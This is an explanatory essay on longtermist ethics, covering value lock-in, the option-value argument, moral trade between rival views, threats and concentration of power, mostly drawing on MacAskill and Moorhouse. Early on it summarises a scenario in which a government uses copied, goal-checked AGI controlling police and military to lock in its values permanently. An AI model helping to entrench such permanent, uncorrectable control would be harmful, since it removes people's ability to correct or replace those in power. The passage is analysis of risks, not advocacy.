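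A society can repeal a law, release prisoners or close its factory farms, but it can't bring back the dead, restore a species that left no DNA, or reach a galaxy that has moved too far away. Correction may come too late for the victims. But if the future lasts a million years, and an error removes 90% of the value of 10,000 of them and leaves the rest unharmed, the loss is only 0.9% of the total.

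Lock-in could make the loss far greater. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that new technology could remove much of what has ended bad regimes in the past. Rulers die, their successors think differently, rivals invade, and unexpected events upset their plans. He describes how a dominant government might avoid all this by using artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work:

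1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI control of the police and the military, which are themselves made up of loyal machines.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that later versions have kept the same goal.

The last step would be like asking America's dead founders how to interpret the Constitution. MacAskill also imagines a Stalin who never dies and fills his government and army with copies of himself. A less brutal society could make its values permanent by designing its children to share them, or by letting people make their own beliefs impossible to change. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, the first settlers could permanently keep whatever they claimed.

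Lock-in could happen gradually. Leaders who were secure in power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers have tried to eliminate rival values before. In the thirteenth century, the Pope's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

The forecast remains speculative, since nobody has built a machine that could keep its goals for a million years. But lock-in can happen even when change is possible, because those in power may never want to change society. This is a natural outcome when they approve of the error.

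To see how much depends on timing, suppose that in each decade there is a chance c that a society corrects its error and a chance l that lock-in makes the error permanent, and that both can't happen in the same decade. The chance that correction comes first is

c / (c + l).

Suppose also that the future is worth 1 if correction comes first and 0.1 if lock-in does, ignoring what is lost in the meantime.

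| Chance of correction per decade | Chance of lock-in per decade | Chance that correction comes first | Average value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 17% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 0.85 |

Only the ratio between the chance of finding the error and the chance of lock-in matters, so doubling the speed of moral inquiry helps as much as halving the risk of lock-in. Faster inquiry might achieve nothing if it also brings forward the technologies that make lock-in possible.

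Anyone who is confident in their values has a reason to lock them in. MacAskill notes that leaving a society open to a later fascist takeover might seem reckless, but a fascist could say the same about leaving it open to liberal democracy. Locking in mistaken values would make the mistake permanent, and at the time it might feel exactly like protecting good ones.

### Leaving the decision to later people

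Some people argue that if we don't know whether the future will be good, we can keep civilisation going and let wiser descendants decide whether it should continue. They could still choose to end it, whereas extinction would be irreversible. This is the option-value argument for preventing extinction.

The online post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people in the worst futures are the least likely to make that choice. Those who want to stop may have no power under a tyranny, and if a society has made a moral error, the people in power don't see any reason to stop. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that preventing extinction is worthwhile, make the same objection. They think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who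 would make worse decisions than we would.

For example, suppose there is a 70% chance of a future worth 0.5 and a 30% chance of one worth −1. The expected value is 0.05. If people in every negative future stopped in time to bring its value to 0, the expected value would rise to 0.35. If this happened in only one in ten negative futures, it would rise to 0.08.

Even careful reflection might not correct a major moral error. A commenter on the post compares the hope that it will to the case of a machine that is programmed to turn the universe into paperclips and first spends a long time deciding whether they should be green or blue. Human societies could also reflect at length and still endorse terrible punishments, or accept vast suffering for the sake of greater happiness. Once people had spread across space, those who changed their minds might be too far away to coordinate with the others.

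The argument still has some force. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, since later people will know more and may find harms they can still prevent. They would also have less drastic options than ending civilisation, such as giving rights to a group they had mistreated. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and if only a minority noticed, it would have to persuade or bargain with the others.

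## Whether rival moral views could share the future

A minority that can't persuade everyone else may still be able to bargain with them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if very few futures are mostly great, the most likely way to reach one is through bargaining between people whose moral views never converge.

### Victoria and Paul

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks the extra money for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering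 at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed their moral views.

Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so both might prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two gifts as worth a net $500 to their own campaign. Each should then accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Ord notes that donors to pro-life and pro-choice charities are in the same position.

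Such deals are rare, and Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul really has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts unbreakable and bargaining very easy, which would solve the first problem. But even with a perfect contract, Victoria couldn't know what Paul would have done without it. Someone who cares nothing for animals might also start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could reduce the gains, but he doubts it would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought made things worse.

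### One galaxy for most people and the rest for a few

The gains could be far larger if groups bargained over space. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people think a common-sense utopia would achieve most of the possible value, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could fill every other reachable galaxy with whatever they think best. Each group would then get a future that is very close to the best possible by its own standards.

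Suppose that the utilitarians own 1% of every galaxy before the deal. Leaving aside any value they see in the majority's way of life, their future is worth 0.01 by their own standards. If they exchange their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other 20 billion galaxies, their future is worth 0.99999999995. The majority gains only a little, but it gives up only galaxies it has no use for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He could acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

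Groups could also trade because they want different kinds of places, such as habitable planets or beautiful regions of space, or because they differ in how much risk they will accept or how soon they want their share. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine this bargaining happening before people have settled much of space, so the groups would exchange claims to galaxies that nobody had reached.

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* applies the same idea to the values of a single person. Its author wants to raise children and go to parties, and also to maximise total wellbeing. The everyday values could be 99% satisfied near Earth, and the more exotic ones 99% satisfied in distant galaxies and the far future. The essay argues that this arrangement is both likely and desirable. It works best if the everyday values don't depend on what happens far away.

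### Bliss and wisdom in the same lives

Two groups with different moral views can sometimes do better by pooling resources than by dividing them. Hedonists might care only about bliss, while people who hold an objective-list theory might care mainly about wisdom. They could agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "hybrid good" for something that scores well on two views.

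If such lives achieved 90% of what was possible on each view, a universe full of them would be worth 0.9 to both groups. An even split would give each group only 0.5 if neither saw any value in the other's half. A hybrid is therefore better than an even split only if it achieves more than half of what is possible on both views. That is unlikely if each view's best use of resources is very specific. If a wise being felt only 1% as much bliss as a happiness machine made from the same matter, the hedonists would rather keep their half for machines.

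Two groups with linear views often have little to trade, because each wants every galaxy and neither can easily give any up. Unless they find a hybrid use of resources that both value highly, the future's value to each group is only the share of resources that group controls. With two equally powerful groups, that is 0.5 each, and with ten it is 0.1 each.

Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. No single activity can count as worship of both gods, so Annie and Bob can each gain only at the other's expense. Either could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, for instance by worshipping in a forest that she wants to protect.

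Much therefore depends on how many people come to hold linear views. Few people hold them today, and altruistic people are unusually likely to, so altruists might face few rivals for the distant galaxies. But reflection with the help of AI could make linear views more common, and very rich people might turn to pursuits they never tire of, such as collecting galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in N people has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with linear preferences of any kind.

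Suppose that everyone has equal power, that these altruists all hold the correct view, and that people without linear preferences give up the distant galaxies for almost nothing. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist of this kind, trade increases their combined share of resources tenfold, to about 1%, and on a linear view the future is worth about 0.01. Even with this gain from trade, one person in 20 would have to be such an altruist for the future's value to reach 0.5.

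Trade can also help people who want the same thing but won't pay for it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who care somewhat about a shared moral good, such as ending factory farming, but more about selfish goods. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on their own luxuries at 1, and a dollar that anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.01. Each person acting alone buys luxuries. If they all agree to spend a dollar on ending factory farming instead, each gives up 1 and gains 10 from the combined $1,000.

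### Acts that people condemn wherever they happen

Dividing territory suits views about how one's own community should live. A religious group that wants to keep its rites, or a conservative one that wants stable marriages and large families, might be content with a planet of its own. But many people who oppose abortion think it kills an innocent person, wherever it happens, and opponents of animal cruelty also object to it everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not sort the disputed questions this way; the distinction is an inference from what these views condemn.

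In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, however, Moorhouse describes someone who would be satisfied if their own part of the universe were as they wanted and the rest contained nothing they found morally repugnant. Owning territory secures the first condition but not the second.

Factory farming shows how much the second condition can matter. On the earlier figures, if a year of farmed life is as bad as a year of human life is good, farming on today's scale cancels 338% of human value. Suppose opponents of farming control half of all territory and ban it there, while the other half farms animals as people do now. By the opponents' standards, the future is worth

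0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 3.38) = −0.69.

The opponents of farmed meat would own half the universe and still think the future worse than extinction. But they could compensate the others for stopping, as Victoria did. If giving up farmed meat lowers the others' wellbeing by only 1%, a few per cent more territory should be more than enough. By the opponents' standards, the value of the future would then rise from −0.69 to about 1. Trade works here because the opponents care much more about farmed meat than the others do.

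Abortion is harder to compromise on because both sides care a great deal. People who defend a right to abortion also object to forced pregnancy wherever it happens, so neither side can give way without a serious moral loss. Both might still help pay for better contraception as a hybrid good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a minority could buy much better treatment for digital minds if this cost their owners little. That would satisfy someone who objects to the minds' suffering, but not someone who objects to anyone owning them.

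Sometimes each side finds the other's ideal intolerable. In a comment on *Stratified Utopia*, a reader imagines one person who sees nature as a "horrid hell-pit of suffering" and another who thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI is a kind of torture. The reader concludes that the two can't compromise. If each thinks the other's world is as bad as their own is good, an even split is worth 0 to both, which is no better than extinction. But a third way of life that each rated at only 0.1 would be an improvement, so both could still gain from a deal, even if neither could call the result a great future.

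The animals and digital minds in these examples take no part in the bargain, so they benefit only if somebody with power cares about them. Ord acknowledges that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who trade, and that it could make things worse by the standards of everyone else. He thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but even such broad participation would not protect beings whose interests no view represents.

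### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, the resources go to uses he may think worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, add that groups might bind themselves to carry out their threats, or even change their own motives to ensure that they do. Unbreakable contracts could therefore help people make credible threats as well as trade honestly.

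Even a few executed threats could do enormous damage on moral views that give bads great weight. In an example from Forethought's notes, people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, this lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points, because 1% of the goods are lost and an equal amount of bads is added. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future becomes negative in value. The table extends this example to other amounts, assuming value is linear and people use all other resources perfectly.

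| Share of resources spent on executed threats | Bads weigh the same as goods | Bads weigh 10 times as much | Bads weigh 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.1 |

If bads and goods weigh equally, threats that were carried out would have to use up more than a quarter of all resources to stop the future from being mostly great.

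A threat can also do harm when nobody carries it out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do make them.

Outlawing threats is the obvious remedy, but an objective line may be very hard to draw. Most legal systems already outlaw blackmail and extortion, yet according to Forethought's notes, existing laws do not exclude every threat that would destroy value, which suggests the difficulty. For example, Bob might say that Alice is threatening to torture animals, while Alice says she is offering not to build a farm. Little public research exists on the problem, partly because writing about threats might encourage them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into it closely.

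### Few rulers and large majorities

If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view. In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, a reader called OscarD points out that a small group drawn at random could also contain unusually many people with the correct view, so the view's average share of power would be the same as in a larger group. Concentration is still bad in expectation, because trade lets a small share of power achieve a disproportionate amount. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had in mind.

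Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people hold the correct view and that the value of the future is the square root of their share of power. If everyone has equal power, the future is worth 0.10. If ten people chosen at random rule the world, there is a 90% chance that none of them holds the correct view, and the average value falls to 0.03. With a single ruler it falls to 0.01. OscarD notes that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which would lower the last two figures further. But Moorhouse adds that giving more people power could also mean that more people create terrible things.

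Moorhouse and MacAskill use a rough calculation to argue that someone who expects little moral agreement should not therefore seek as much power as they can. Suppose a person has a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth, by their standards, if they ruled alone. Becoming a hundred times more powerful would raise that fraction to a millionth. But if many people would converge on the correct view, and the future would be worth 0.1 on the same scale if humanity survived, then raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add about as much value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think one person's life's work can achieve more than that. They say the argument doesn't apply to people who are already extremely powerful.

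Spreading power widely doesn't guarantee good bargains either. If a majority can ban whatever it likes, it may ban something it mildly dislikes but a minority values enormously. A simple vote gives weak and strong preferences equal weight, whereas in a market the minority could pay for permission. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group instead of considering what would be best.

The timing of bargaining also matters. Many people today would be satisfied with enough for a wonderful life, and might sell their claim to a distant galaxy for very little. Once they are so rich that more comfort adds nothing, they may want the galaxy as well. Bargaining early could therefore produce a better result, but people would then make permanent decisions before reflecting much on morality.

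### The prospects on each kind of view

Moorhouse and MacAskill judge how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future under several kinds of moral view. In the middle column, they assume that people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

| If the correct view has | With some executed threats | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on value, subtracts bads from goods first, and does not weigh bads very heavily | Likely | Likely |
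| An upper limit on value, subtracts bads from goods first, and weighs bads heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| An upper limit on value, and counts goods and bads separately | Unlikely, with a value of 0 at most and probably below 0 if bads have no comparable limit | Likely |
| No upper limit on value, and does not weigh bads heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless rival views can share resources | Unlikely, with the same exception |
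| No upper limit on value, and weighs bads heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Two of these verdicts seem too simple. In the second row, the result depends on the scale of the threats. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods and threats use up 0.5% of resources, goods still outweigh bads, so a vast civilisation would be close to the upper limit. If threats use up 1%, bads outweigh goods, and the same civilisation would be worse than extinction.

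The third row's verdict for a future without threats also seems too hopeful. On that view, one star system's worth of cruelty among 10²² star systems is enough to stop the future from being mostly great, and people can be cruel without threatening anyone. Even without threats, the future would be mostly great only if trade eliminated almost every other bad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent threats, even if doing so requires sacrifices. They also conclude that we should give a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this could achieve a near-best future on many of those views while taking very little from the others. When we are unsure which view is correct, how much this adds depends on how we compare value between them.

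### MacAskill's estimates

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated the future's expected value at less than 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered his estimate slightly, to 5–10%, after analysing them in more depth.

These figures are for what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "Flourishing", the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids a near-worthless one this century. They are averages, so an estimate of 7% could mean that the future will almost certainly be worth about 0.07, or that it has a 7% chance of being worth 1 and will otherwise be worth nothing. They are also MacAskill's best guesses, not the output of a model. In his summary with Moorhouse, he says that the prospect of partial agreement and trade puts the figure comfortably above 1%, if we set aside the risk of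 suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls "a big caveat". Threats are one of the main dangers of bargaining, so that risk is hard to set aside.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some but not all people hold correct views and those people have significant power, and that this combination is very specific and perhaps unlikely. The objection is strong if the correct view is linear, because a tiny minority would then probably get only a tiny share of what it wants. It is weaker if the correct view is easy to satisfy, since its supporters would need few resources. People who don't know which view is correct still have reason to want bargains that improve the future according to most of the rival views.

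*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the case that very good futures are rare. In a comment, Carl Shulman argues that if the future's value is the product of a great many factors, any improvement we make will still leave most of them wrong. A tenfold gain, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the maximum value, would achieve almost nothing. Shulman therefore thinks much more is at stake in worlds where better knowledge, greater wealth and improved bargaining would systematically get things right. In those worlds, the priority is to prevent a disruption such as a permanent dictatorship.

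MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. With 100 factors Shulman would be right, but with five a civilisation might already have got four right, and correcting the last could make an enormous difference. He accepts Shulman's reasoning where the future would go well because people converge on the best moral views and promote them, but not where it would go well only because the correct view is easy to satisfy. He argues that we can't assume a near-best future matters as much on an easily satisfied view as on one that is much harder to satisfy.
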